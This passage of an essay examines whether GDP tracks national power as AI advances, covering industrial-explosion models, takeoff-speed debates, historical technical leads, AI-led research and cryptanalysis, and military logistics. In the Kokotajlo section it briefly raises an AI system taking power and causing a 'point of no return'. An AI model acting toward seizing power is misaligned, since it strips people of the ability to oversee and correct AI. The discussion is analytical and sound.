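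Counting shells can also mislead, because a cheap drone can hit a vehicle that would otherwise take dozens of shells. A country can therefore gain firepower while the tonnage of munitions it produces falls. An analyst who counts physical output has to know which weapons will matter, and that can change during a war.

### Scarce materials and energy

Binder's economy is closed, so it makes everything it needs. Real countries import many essential parts, and the tables record the price of those parts but not whether the country could make them itself. A country with plenty of steel and robots might still be unable to make the advanced chips that control the robots.

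Minerals raise the same issue. Binder finds that metals are abundant enough to cause little trouble, since mining is only about 1 percent of output and even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. But he considers the whole world's supply, whereas a country in conflict can use only what it controls or can buy. Dysprosium, a rare earth that helps motor magnets withstand heat, comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. Magnets without rare earths store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so motors that use them are bulkier or weaker.

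Energy is a larger constraint. The world has already extracted about half of its recoverable oil, and Binder calculates that building even a few times today's stock of factories and equipment would use up most of the rest. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would badly damage the climate. If the economy ran entirely on electricity from solar panels with batteries, at projected 2030 costs, its doubling time would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years, compared with 1.4 years using nuclear power. Energy would therefore slow an industrial explosion but not prevent it, and a country that could not expand its power supply would fall behind one that could.

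NATO's experience suggests that such limits appear early. In his July 2026 speech, Rutte told arms companies that their factories needed reliable energy, secure supply chains and, above all, skilled people. AI that ran machines well would ease the shortage of skilled people, after which energy and materials would matter more.

### Regulation and the pace of construction

Governments could also delay or forbid the change, but slow construction alone would not stop it. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. In Binder's model, even if materials sat in a new building for an average of two years before it produced anything, the doubling time would rise only from 0.9 to 1.4 years.

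Binder argues that bans on robot factories would fail because the profits would be enormous: if one American state forbade the factories, they would move to another, and if the United States forbade them, China could build a much larger industrial base. This is a good reason to expect some country to allow them, but that country may not be the one with the best AI. Davidson and MacAskill consider in the Forethought podcast whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. A government that can seize land and ignore local objections might build faster, even with somewhat worse AI.

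Binder's argument that competition would defeat regulation also suggests that countries would reinvest most of their output. If two countries start equal and can both grow at 80 percent a year, then after two years the one that reinvests everything will produce about twice as much as the one that reinvests half. Voters might not accept consuming so little, but a government that let them consume more would fall behind in industrial power.

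### Whether AI that does office work can run machines

Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also do physical work. Some remote jobs require spatial reasoning, real-time control and predicting how objects will move. People have long used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material and perform surgery, which shows that a machine can do skilled work if something competent controls it. Amputees have farmed and welded with simple hooks, so a robot may not need humanlike hands.

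AI could write software, do research and run a company's accounts without being able to control a robot in real time. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical work to be harder to automate because it is more varied and data about it is scarce and expensive to collect. Few plumbers, for example, leave the kind of written record of their work that software developers do.

If physical work lags behind, thinking faster will have limited value. Suppose that making a product takes 40 hours of planning and 60 hours of physical work by the same group of people. AI that did all the planning instantly would let them make at most 67 percent more. Konrad Kording and a colleague extend this idea in a model discussed on the podcast Justified Posteriors. The model divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector, and output levels off however much AI improves. Whether AI can expand the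 physical sector by building and running machines explains most of the difference from Binder's result.

Binder replies that a few tasks only people can do would not matter much. If people were needed for one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers. That calculation assumes workers can move to the remaining tasks and learn them quickly. It would be wrong for a time if the last task were, for example, repairing chipmaking equipment, which few people know how to do.

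A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, wrote that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. This is fair, because the input-output tables describe what factories need, not when AI will be able to run them. Better evidence would be AI that can keep an ordinary factory running for months, repair its machines and switch it to a new product without human help.

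## The case that a technical lead outweighs economic size, and AI that does research

An economy with automated factories would still need years to build enough of them to outproduce its rivals. A country that could read its rivals' secret messages, or destroy a city with a single bomb, might not need to outproduce them. People who emphasize a narrow technical lead therefore expect a small amount of output in the right field to matter more than total output. If they are right, AI that does research, including research on AI, would add the most to a country's power.

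### Why power could shift before growth speeds up

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that AI could determine who controls the future before the world economy grows noticeably faster (about 9 percent a year or more). Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, is mainly concerned with a "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks of AI. An AI system might cause this by taking power, or a company or government might cause it by using AI to get what it wants. The same reasoning applies to a state that gains a commanding lead over its rivals.

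New AI capabilities can both speed up growth and shift power, but the two effects may require different capabilities and take different lengths of time. Suppose that AI able to run most businesses arrives in 2030 and takes six years to spread widely enough to speed up growth. AI able to disable a rival's defenses arrives in 2032 and takes a year to use. Power then shifts in 2033, three years before growth speeds up, even though the economically useful AI came first.

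One reason to expect that order is that AI with a new ability tends to be expensive at first. AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people do to speed up growth, but a single very capable system might be enough to advise an army or a political faction, even if it cost $1 million a day. That is $365 million a year, less than 0.1 percent of American military spending.

Politics and war can also move faster than an economy. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire in about two years, whereas companies using AI to make new products have to design and test them, build factories and compete with established firms. If AI speeds up research, much better systems could appear before anyone has finished deploying the earlier ones.

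Governments might also hoard the technology. In a cold war between superpowers, most of the best AI research might not be for sale, so growth would stay slow even though AI could speed it up. Regulation could also slow growth. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* discusses the view that governments will keep all but the most revolutionary AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine. Such rules would not stop an intelligence agency from using the same AI.

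In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett adds that steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required costly restructuring. Such technologies can lower output while firms adjust to them.

Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return could come before growth speeds up or years after, and that this uncertainty is enough to make GDP a poor guide. Some delays do slow military use of AI more than commercial use. Armed forces often take a decade or more to buy a new aircraft or radar, and a bank may well adopt AI sooner than they do.

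### Christiano's case for watching output

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the GDP-based definition that Kokotajlo was criticizing. AI Impacts quotes him as defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, and he considered output a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages.

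Christiano reasons that a weaker version of a technology is easier to build, and that slightly weaker AI would have almost as large an impact. By the time any country had AI that could give it dominance, the whole world would already have used something nearly as good for a while, and growth would already be fast. Kokotajlo reports in a later review of his essay that Christiano still held this view. One of Christiano's reasons was that AI products could have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so firms could profit from each version before a much better one appeared.

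Even if Christiano is right about the order, GDP may give little warning. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1 percent of output and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 2 percent a year. After five years, the AI part is 32 times as large, but the whole economy is still growing by less than 5 percent a year. After ten years, it is growing by 47 percent a year. Although AI improved at the same pace throughout, a government watching total output would have noticed little in the first five years.

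Kokotajlo would rather judge a takeoff by whether small failures give warning of larger ones, how many projects have advanced AI, and how worried people are about it. These are closer to what matters but much harder to measure. He thinks AI companies' share prices would be a better indicator than world GDP, though still not a good one.

Christiano names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule. Uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction below a critical mass, so half the required amount produces no nuclear explosion. AI has mostly behaved like an ordinary technology, with firms finding uses for each weaker version, but particular abilities could still have thresholds. For example, a method that makes a code 1,000 times easier to break has no practical effect if breaking it still takes 1,000 years, but a second improvement of the same size could cut that to one year.

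### Europe's conquests before the Industrial Revolution

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European expansion. By 1700, he writes, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Growth in world output did not speed up much until about 1850. Whatever gave Europeans their advantage therefore worked long before it showed up in world GDP.

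Economic size was also a poor guide to power at sea. The best-known estimates for 1700 put China and India at more than a fifth of world output each, and Britain at about 3 percent. Yet British and Dutch ships controlled long-distance trade in Asian waters, and neither China nor India had a fleet that could threaten Europe.

Christiano objected that growth was already unusually fast by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries. Population is a reasonable proxy for output when most people live near subsistence. Kokotajlo replied with figures for world output, in which growth rises from about 0.1 percent a year to nearly 0.3 percent over the same periods. He agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better indicator than world GDP, and that the precedent supported him less than he had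 thought. But he maintained that the point of no return had already passed by the time anyone could have recognized the speed-up, around 1700.

That last claim is doubtful for Asia. In 1662 Chinese forces under Koxinga drove the Dutch out of Taiwan. In 1690 the English East India Company lost a war with the Mughal Empire and had to pay an indemnity and ask for a pardon. Britain conquered most of India between 1757 and 1818, while British industry was starting to grow quickly, and defeated China only in 1842. Europeans had taken sea routes, islands and coastal forts by 1700, but they did not defeat India or China, the two largest economies, until European growth had sped up.

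The Americas support Kokotajlo's argument better, although technology only partly explains the conquest. Smallpox and other diseases killed a large share of the population, and Cortés fought alongside tens of thousands of local allies. Europeans still did not control large areas of both continents in 1700.

### Four technologies that cost little compared with GDP

Twentieth-century cases are better documented and involve clearer technical leads. The table shows three in which a little spending had a large effect and one in which it failed.

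| Technology | Outlay | What it supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb | About $1.9 billion, or 0.2% of US GDP in 1942–45 | Bombs that could each destroy a city | Helped end the war with Japan |
| North Korean nuclear weapons and missiles | About $3 billion up to 2012, by South Korean estimates | Around 50 warheads by 2025 | Deter attack, but have not ended sanctions |
| German synthetic ammonia (Haber-Bosch) | A plant opened in 1913 and a larger one in 1917 | Nitrates for explosives without imports | Helped Germany fight on until 1918 |
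| German V-2 missile | About 2 billion marks, or $0.5 billion | About 3,200 missiles launched | Little effect on the war |

GDP can be a poor measure of strategic power, as the atomic bomb shows. Without the Manhattan Project, the United States would not have had the most powerful weapon in the world, but its GDP in 1945 would have been almost the same, because the workers and materials would have gone to other war production.

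The bomb gave the United States less power to coerce than its destructiveness suggests. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin even though only the United States had nuclear weapons. The United States then had only about 50 bombs, and Soviet leaders may have doubted that it would use them over Berlin. A country with a technical lead still has to complete the last two steps of conversion, making enough weapons and using them effectively.

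North Korea has a GDP of roughly $30 billion, about a sixtieth of South Korea's. Its nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous for any attacker, although its artillery near Seoul already made one somewhat dangerous. The nuclear weapons have been less useful for forcing other countries to make concessions. North Korea's tests brought heavier sanctions, and its leader's summits with the American president in 2018 and 2019 did not get them lifted.

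North Korea is also weak evidence for the value of a technical *lead*, because it copied weapons that other countries had developed decades earlier and had outside help, including centrifuge technology from Pakistan. The case does show that one kind of output can matter far out of proportion to its cost, even when a country is far behind in everything else.

Conversely, Germany in 1914 had a large economy but depended on Chilean nitrates to make explosives and fertilizer. The British navy cut off that supply, and German stocks would have lasted less than a year. The chemist Fritz Haber had shown how to make ammonia from hydrogen and atmospheric nitrogen, and the chemical company BASF, where Carl Bosch led the work, had opened the first plant in 1913. BASF then learned to convert the ammonia into nitrates and was doing so on a large scale by mid-1915.

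Ammonia was a tiny part of German output, but without it the army might have run out of shells. An input-output table would show that nitrates were the bottleneck, but not that a laboratory was about to remove it. The technology let Germany fight for longer, but not win. Germany still did not have enough nitrogen for both shells and fields, so farms went short of fertilizer and the food shortage grew worse.

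The V-2 was at least as clear a technical lead. It was the first long-range ballistic missile, and no defense could stop one in flight. The program took a share of Germany's output similar to the Manhattan Project's share of America's, though Germany's economy was only about a third the size. But each missile carried only about a ton of explosive and often missed its target by several kilometers. The whole campaign delivered about 3,200 tons, less than the 4,900 or so that British bombers dropped on Dortmund on a single day in March 1945.

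The missile killed roughly 5,000 people, fewer than the number of prisoners who died in the camp and tunnels where it was built. Ballistic missiles became far more important later, when armed forces fitted them with nuclear warheads. Germany had the missile in 1944, before other countries had invented the warhead that made it worth using.

These cases suggest that the size of a technical lead is a poor guide to the power it will bring. Synthetic ammonia mattered because it replaced something an army could not fight without, and the atomic bomb mattered because a handful of bombs could destroy as much as thousands of bombers. The V-2 was an expensive way to do what aircraft already did better. Four famous cases cannot show how often such investments succeed, though. People tend to remember the successes, and there may be many more expensive failures that few have heard of.

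### Whether the leader needed a large economy

The atomic bomb cost little enough relative to American GDP that several countries could have afforded it. If Germany's economy was a third the size of America's, the same program would have cost it about 0.7 percent of GDP.

The United States needed its large economy to build the atomic bomb quickly and to insure against mistakes. In 1942 nobody knew which method of producing bomb material would work, so the government paid for several at once, including different ways of enriching uranium and reactors to make plutonium. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, received only about 4 percent of the money. Most of the rest went to enormous plants in Tennessee and Washington State, which needed a great deal of electricity and were beyond the reach of enemy bombers. German officials decided in 1942 that they could not build a bomb in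 time to affect the war.

Later countries could skip the methods that had failed. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 with a much smaller economy than America's, helped by spies in the American program. Pakistan and North Korea followed with even smaller economies. A large economy was therefore close to a requirement for building the first bomb, but later countries could manage with far less.

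The data centers that train and run the leading models are AI's equivalent of those plants. The large American lead in computing capacity fits the view that size matters for being first. But once a company has a good model, each use of it can be cheap. AI-assisted codebreaking now takes roughly $100,000 and a week of work per publishable result. Almost any government could afford that if it had access to the model.

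### How much research AI now does

The clearest figures come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August. The figure had been 1 percent in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

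The estimate uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation on this scale.

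Having Claude grade Claude is a weakness, since the grader could be too generous in ways that outsiders cannot check. The share of work that AI leads also differs from the speed-up it provides. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 35 percent faster. A larger speed-up would have to come from the tasks that people and Claude do together.

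An outside assessment suggests that the total effect is larger. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data and staff for about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that AI caused much of the acceleration.

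METR also cautioned that the speed-up might apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of what the assessors found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. This small example of hoarding makes it hard for outsiders, including foreign governments, to tell how large Anthropic's lead is.

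AI's success rate on a benchmark that requires it to reproduce published results from the original code and data rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Choosing what to investigate has been harder for AI than carrying out instructions, but AI has improved at that too. In a test at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

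All this evidence concerns research that can be done on a computer. It is directly relevant to AI that improves AI, the feedback behind most of the runaway leads in Sytsma's simulation, but much less relevant to research on engines, materials or warheads.

### What AI found in cryptography

Cryptography is the clearest case so far of AI research that directly affects state power. Governments, banks and armed forces rely on encryption, and a country that broke it could read its rivals' messages or forge their digital signatures.

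In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the work took the model about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key by a factor of 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸ (about 275 billion), which an ordinary computer can carry out. The larger versions are still impractical to attack. The model also found a new attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, neither result affects any system in use.

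On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a form of encryption that people are already adopting. It hides information in geometric problems that are hard to solve. One paper presents the main result, a quantum algorithm for attacking the kind of structured lattices behind two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three strengthen confidence in slower systems that use unstructured lattices.

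CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, explains why the attack does not break the standards. A structured lattice has several components, and the cost of the attack depends on their size, *n*, and their number, *k*. For a fixed *k*, the cost grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. If the exponent were exactly log₂ *n*, raising *n* from 256 to 1,024 would increase the cost from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰. If the cost grew like 2ⁿ instead, it would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴. Larger components therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

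But the multiple grows with *k*, and it is very large for the actual standards, which keep *n* at 256 and add components to increase security. Even for their smallest versions, the panel estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still much too slow to be practical. The panel expects the new attack to improve, but does not know whether it will ever become practical.

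How Anthropic released its findings also matters for power. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the results came from unreleased Claude models and that the company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16. The US government had the findings two weeks before other governments could read them. If the attack had been practical, that would have been long enough to protect some of its own systems or to use the attack against others.

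Some findings remain secret. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a joint statement in which the two companies reassured the public about unpublished weaknesses found by unreleased models, but recommended a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) notes that Amazon and Apple had joined the US National Security Agency in urging that move. The companies appear to be withholding the findings for safety rather than national advantage, but the situation still resembles Kokotajlo's hoarding scenario, in that AI has produced knowledge of strategic interest, nobody is selling it, and world growth has not visibly accelerated.

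### Why code converts faster than weapon designs

Exploiting a weakness in software doesn't require a factory. Once a researcher has found the weakness, a computer can check it, and a programmer or an AI can write the code that exploits it. Copying that code costs almost nothing, so an attacker who can break into one machine can often break into thousands with the same flaw. Breaking encryption can also expose old messages, because spies may have stored intercepted messages that they could not read at the time.

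A new weapon can fail for physical reasons that its designers did not know about. At Los Alamos, physicists planned to set off the explosion by firing one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 they measured the first samples from a reactor and found that this plutonium would react too early and ruin the bomb. They switched to a design that compressed the plutonium with explosives, and tested it in July 1945. Faster thinking would have helped with the new design, but discovering the problem had to wait until a reactor had made the samples.

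If research takes a share *r* of a project's total time and AI makes research *s* times as fast, the whole project goes 1/((1 − *r*) + *r*/*s*) times as fast. If AI made research ten times as fast, a cyberattack that is 90 percent research would be ready about five times as quickly. A missile program that is 20 percent research, with the rest spent on tests, tooling and production, would speed up by only 22 percent.

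Simulation can replace some tests. The United States has maintained its nuclear weapons without explosive tests since 1992, but its simulations draw on data from more than 1,000 earlier tests. A country without such data would have less to base its simulations on. AI could also improve existing weapons, for example with software that helps a drone find its target after losing its radio link. If a country already had a large drone force, such an upgrade could spread through it in days.

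Discoveries in code face obstacles too. An attack on a power grid needs a way into the network, and using a weakness may destroy its value by revealing it to defenders, who can then repair it. Some findings in cryptography also depend on hardware. The lattice attack would need a large quantum computer, which is hard to build, as well as a much better algorithm.

Britain's codebreaking in World War II shows both the value and the limits of a technical lead. At its peak, Bletchley Park employed about 9,000 people, a tiny share of the British workforce. They helped convoys avoid submarines by reading German naval messages. But Britain still needed ships, and the advantage depended on Germany continuing to trust its codes.

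### Why the most valuable AI may not bring the most power

Matthew Barnett, who had supported Kokotajlo's argument in 2020, and Ege Erdil argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, not from research. The basic figures support their view. The United States spends about 3.5 percent of its GDP on research and development, while more than half of GDP goes to pay for labor. Even if AI did all the research, most paid work would remain.

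They also argue that AI that could take over research completely would need so many skills that it could do most other jobs too. Researchers handle equipment, manage people and deal with unexpected failures. If so, there will be no long period in which AI does all the research while the rest of the economy stays the same. Anthropic's figures are compatible with this view. Claude leads a quarter of the work in a field that is unusually favorable to AI because feedback is fast and few tasks are physical, and it does none of the work entirely alone.

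Barnett and Erdil's claim is about value, but power depends on differences between countries. Suppose that AI office workers raise GDP by $1 trillion in each of two rival countries of equal size. Both become richer, but neither gains on the other. One of them then spends $10 billion on research that finds a way to shut down the other's air defenses for a week. The office workers add 100 times as much to GDP as the research does, but the research could matter more to a government deciding whether to attack or give way.

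Market value and military value can conflict. Davidson points out that selling AI abroad raises GDP but helps rivals catch up. A secret way into another country's networks is worth most to a government that shares it with no one, and it may never have a market price.

Broad automation would still matter more in a long war. It would free workers for the army and arms factories, and provide the power stations and machines to mass-produce a new weapon. The Allies could survive the V-2 partly because their economies were building thousands of bombers. Research can outweigh this advantage when its result works immediately and in small numbers, as a few discoveries in code might. For most weapons, if AI speeds up only the research, a country still has to wait for its factories to produce them.

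## The case that organization decides, and AI in logistics and planning

An army can waste a new weapon that factories delivered on time if the ammunition is at the wrong port or the crews don't know how to use the weapon under fire. People who stress organization think armies differ so much in how well they use their resources that this skill often matters more than the quantity of resources. If they are right, AI that helps armed forces plan, move supplies and make decisions could greatly increase a country's power while barely changing its GDP.

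In the earlier example, Country A's forces got half the possible value out of $50 billion of equipment, so their effective force was 25. If better planning raised that share from a half to three-fifths, effective force would rise to 30. To get the same increase from growth alone, Country A would have to raise its GDP by 20 percent, or $200 billion.

### Knorr's three parts of war potential

Knorr (1956), in *War Potential of Nations*, divided a country's latent military strength into economic capacity, the will to fight and the administrative skill of its government. According to his later encyclopedia article *Military Power Potential*, economic capacity is the stock of people, factories and other resources that the armed forces could use. Motivation determines how much of that stock society is willing to give them, and administrative competence determines how much force they get out of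 it. A rich country whose people would give up nothing for the military would therefore have no war potential.

Knorr accepts gross national product (GNP) as a rough index of economic capacity, but adds that capacity also depends on how closely a country's output resembles what an army needs and how fast the economy can switch to war production. Germany made only a fifth as many munitions in 1939 as in 1944. Knorr expected advanced, fast-growing economies to switch more easily because they are used to change, so GNP may also partly indicate flexibility.

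Administrative competence includes how well officials gather and use information, coordinate scattered operations and compare options. Much of this is office work, which AI can already help with. AI could also reduce the motivation a country needs to fight, since a government that sends drones asks fewer citizens to risk their lives. Experts interviewed for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper, warned that AI could make war politically easier in this way.

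Knorr concedes that motivation and competence are very hard to measure, because judging in peacetime what an army can do is even harder than counting what goes into it. This is a serious drawback for a government that wants to compare rivals before a war. He also accepts that the coalitions with more people and larger economies won both world wars. In his view, a side with much less industrial potential would need a very large advantage in something else, such as generalship or surprise, to make up for it. Organski and Kugler's *The War Ledger* takes a similar position and predicts winners from a country's resources and its political system's ability to mobilize them.

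### Stephen Biddle on how armies fight

The political scientist Stephen Biddle (not the Biddle of *Coercion Theory*) makes the bolder claim in his 2004 book *Military Power* that force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons in battle, explains victory better than numbers or technology do. By 1918 firepower had become so deadly that troops in the open could not survive it. The armies that did well adopted what Biddle calls the modern system. Attackers spread out, used cover and advanced in small groups while their own guns forced the defenders to take cover. Defenders hid, arranged their positions many miles deep and held back reserves.

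Biddle found that standard measures of material strength, such as GNP, population and the size of the armed forces, predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss. He also studied individual battles. In March 1918 the two sides on the Western Front were nearly equal in strength, yet the Germans advanced about 40 miles in two weeks, after years when huge offensives had gained only a few miles. In July 1944 three British armored divisions attacked near Caen after a massive air raid, and a deep German defense stopped them within about seven miles.

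In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000. Biddle attributes this to the combination of American technology and Iraqi mistakes. Iraqi units often failed to post sentries or dig in properly, which left them exposed to tanks that could hit them from far away. He argues that the same technology would have achieved much less against a more skillful enemy.

However, an army can win a battle and still lose the war. The German offensive of 1918 used up soldiers Germany could not replace, and Germany lost the war eight months later. Britain, by contrast, quickly replaced the tanks it lost near Caen.

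Beckley replies that material power looks weak in such tests because the indicators are bad, and that his own measure predicts winners better. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) cites an earlier study in which Beckley found, across hundreds of battles and wars from 1898 to 1987, that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively.

But income per head may partly measure organization, because rich countries tend to have better-educated recruits and more people who have run complicated operations. Beckley's results therefore suggest that wealth and military skill usually go together, but they don't show which of them wins wars. AI might weaken that link, since a rich country whose army resists new methods could fall behind a poorer one that buys the same commercial software and reorganizes around it.

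### Ding on the spread of electricity

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that power shifts over decades toward the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely, even if another country invented it. General-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, keep improving and can be used in many industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to its success in spreading machine tools across many industries and training enough engineers to use them.

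This argument partly supports using GDP as a yardstick. A technology that raises productivity everywhere helps arms factories as well as shoe factories, and the gain eventually shows up in GDP, though the delay can be long. Industry began using electric generators in the 1870s, but Ding and Dafoe date the full effect on manufacturing productivity to the 1920s. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy, because the motor still drove every machine through the same shafts and belts. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor.

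Armies and navies adopted electricity one use at a time. French troops used searchlights during the siege of Paris in 1870, and the telegraph helped Prussia mobilize quickly for the same war. By 1914 about half of the British battle fleet could fire its guns together from a central control position. During World War I, British radio intelligence tracked German submarines. Ding and Dafoe argue that electricity affected military power through the sum of many such uses, some of them minor, and that nobody could have foreseen most of them when the technology was new.

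Ding and Dafoe also argue that a military needs a strong civilian industry behind it to benefit fully from a technology with uses across the economy. Russia pioneered radio jamming in its 1904 war with Japan, but its electrical industry was too weak to exploit the technology widely. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe compare this record with Russia's adoption of submarines, which did not depend on such a technology. If Russia kept up in submarines but fell behind in electricity, its weak electrical industry explains the difference better than a general inability to adopt new weapons.

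Russia was also much poorer than Britain, so the case fits Beckley's view too. Some scholars expect general-purpose technologies to narrow military gaps. Michael Horowitz, for example, suggests that AI might spread quickly to armed forces around the world if commercial firms drive its development. Ding and Dafoe answer that buying one generator did not electrify an army. Likewise, a defense ministry can rent a leading AI model in a day, but it still needs engineers to connect the model to its records and officers who know when to trust it.

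A country can also adopt a technology successfully without gaining much military power. Parameshwara and Gupta (2025), in *General-Purpose Technology and the Dominance of Nations*, describe how India, which did not invent the computer, raised its exports of IT services from under $100 million in 1991 to $194 billion in 2023. The industry greatly increased India's GDP, but about four-fifths of its revenue came from exports, so most of its work served foreign clients rather than the Indian army.

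### The DART planner in the Gulf War

AI can add to military power more directly through logistics, because better planning can get more out of the ships and aircraft a country already owns. The best-known example is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which American planners used after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

A military transport plan is a large database of the units and supplies to move, with the dates when commanders need them. Planners use a simulation to check whether the available ships and aircraft can deliver everything on time. If not, they change the plan and run the simulation again. DART helped planners create, test and revise plans quickly.

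According to BBN's *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), engineers installed the first version of DART at US Transportation Command in mid-August, about two weeks after the invasion, and kept developing it through the fall and winter. Planners used it for parts of the operation, and BBN reports that it cut routine plan analysis from three days to one. BBN, which helped build DART, does not say who made that estimate or how.

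Saving two days helps when commanders keep changing which units to send, but two days is a small part of the time needed to move an army. The first of the Navy's fast cargo ships took about two weeks to get from Georgia to Saudi Arabia.

A much larger claim about DART is that it paid back everything the US government had invested in AI research over 30 years. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, traces this claim to an August 1994 Department of Commerce report. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used AI textbook makes a narrower claim, that DART repaid only the investment by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

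Tate's claim remains unproven. He gives no calculation, and he was introducing work from the research program that produced DART. The savings would have had to be very large. DARPA's Strategic Computing program alone was a billion-dollar effort over ten years, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, although some of the money went to computer hardware. Faster office work could not have saved that much, since even 1,000 planners at $100,000 each would cost only $100 million a year. DART could have repaid the investment only by greatly reducing the number of ships and aircraft the operation needed.

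### What scheduling cannot supply

In 1978 the US government ran an exercise that simulated a sudden attack on Western Europe by the Soviet Union and its allies. *So Many, So Much, So Far, So Fast* (Matthews and Holt 1995), an official history of the Gulf War deployment, describes two failures in the exercise. The officers in charge of airlift received 27 approved requests to move the same unit to 27 different places, which good software could have caught. But most of the 400,000 American troops in Europe also "died" in the first weeks because the United States could not resupply them with ammunition. Software could have helped with this only if the ammunition and the means to carry it existed.

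The same limit appeared in 1990. By mid-August, 95 percent of the working C-5 transport aircraft and 90 percent of the working C-141s were flying, so planners had few spare aircraft to assign. By December, nearly 10,300 tons of cargo were waiting in the United States for a flight, and Transportation Command diverted some of it to ships. The *Antares*, one of the eight fast cargo ships, had failed to complete its voyage, so another ship had to bring its cargo, and an Army division was complete three weeks later than planned.

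Suppose an army's ships could carry 1,000 tons a day with a perfect schedule, but the current schedule uses only 60 percent of their capacity, so the army receives 600 tons. If AI raises the share to 80 percent, deliveries rise by a third, to 800 tons. But if factories and depots can supply only 900 tons a day, even a perfect schedule will deliver no more than 900. To get more, the country has to increase production.

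Some apparent shortages come from poor information. In the Gulf War the Army ordered far more than it needed because it did not track what it had already ordered, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon deploys logistics experts to manage massive troop rotation* (2004). The extra orders took up space that other cargo could have used. Even an ordinary database could help prevent this if everyone used it.

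Getting everyone to use the same system has been the harder part. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sense-and-Respond Logistics* quotes Representative Joel Hefley, who complained that the Pentagon had spent vast amounts on logistics systems after 1991 with little to show for it. The services still had separate, incompatible systems. By contrast, Defense Media Network's *Gulf War Logistics Marvels Made the Left Hook Work* credits much of the success in 1991 to two changes that needed no AI. The American commander put one general, Gus Pagonis, in charge of all logistics so the services would not compete for supplies, and Pagonis placed depots close to the front.

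Such reforms can take longer than writing software. The 1978 exercise showed that the United States needed a single transport command, but the government did not create one until 1987, and its charter limited it mainly to wartime. Matthews and Holt found that Paul Butcher, then an admiral on the Navy staff, had added that restriction shortly before the charter was final. Butcher was the command's deputy chief during the Gulf War and saw how badly the switch from peacetime to wartime arrangements went. He later called his edit one of the "dumbest things" he had done in his career.

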